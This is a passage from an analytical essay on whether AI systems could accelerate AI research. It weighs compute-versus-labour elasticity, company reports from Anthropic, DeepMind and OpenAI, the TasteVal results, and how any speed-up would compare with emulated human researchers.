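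| Elasticity between researchers' work and computing power | Greatest possible speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The argument therefore depends on small differences in the elasticity, and the data don't yet show its value precisely enough to settle it. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from ten years of data on computing power and staff at four leading AI companies. One version of their model implied that researchers could easily replace computing power. When they accounted for how large the leading AI models had become, the estimate implied that researchers could hardly replace it at all.

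Davidson replies that researchers with plenty of time would choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early. More efficient software would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. The critics' best answer is that some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to run large experiments. Both points are probably right. If so, a shortage of computing power would slow the explosion more over time, as researchers ran out of useful small experiments.

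### AI research in 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude's share took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. With a share of 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast, so the growth in Claude's share matters more than its present level.

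In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt, the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate despite the amount of code AI was writing. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and changes in how it invested in its organization.

But a few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may refer to different models or periods. The October report is the stronger evidence because it is based on a measurement, but it could soon be out of date.

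The clearest sign of acceleration is the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published its record of this loss on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further improvement normally takes much more computing.

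A sevenfold acceleration is large, but the record of losses doesn't show how much of it came from AI systems doing research rather than from human ideas, better data or more chips. Loss also measures prediction, and a model that predicts code better may not finish a programmer's work seven times sooner. OpenAI's post says AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so the company seems to expect that the main effect is still to come.

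*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which bears on the dispute over experiments, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

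If computing power were the only limit on research, a researcher 2.3 times as efficient would make progress 2.3 times as fast on the same chips, which supports Davidson's reply to his critics. The trend can't continue forever, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments. Eight tasks are too few to tell how close that limit is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, and particle physics and drug development less. To illustrate a tenfold acceleration, they imagine the last hundred years with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

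### What would carry over to emulations

The delays the critics describe would also apply to emulated researchers, because a training run takes the same time whoever designed it. The computing needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, but this would not directly help an emulation, because emulations are not trained that way. Its engineers would have to find their own ways to reduce computing, such as the simpler model cells that might allow 20 or 30 times human speed.

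The TasteVal result would not carry over to emulations, because Opus 5.5 did better than the experts, while an emulated expert would start out exactly as good as the original. The emulation could spend a subjective month planning each experiment, which would probably help, but an AI could do the same. Lowering pretraining loss, which improves AI models, would not improve an emulation.

Anthropic's estimate probably understates what an emulation could do. A copy of one of its research engineers could presumably lead all of that engineer's work from the first day, without a gradual rise from 1 per cent to 26. But running the copy at five times human speed would take about 20,000 chips, which the company needs for experiments. As long as emulations need so many chips, a laboratory short of computing power would do better to let the human engineer think at the usual speed and use the chips to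 test the engineer's ideas.

This would change if emulations arrived late, when chips were plentiful. Better brain scans might then be the last thing needed, and a project could run millions of copies soon after its first success, as Shulman imagined. By then, though, AI systems would probably have been doing the same research for many years, and the emulated engineers would be looking for improvements the AI had missed.
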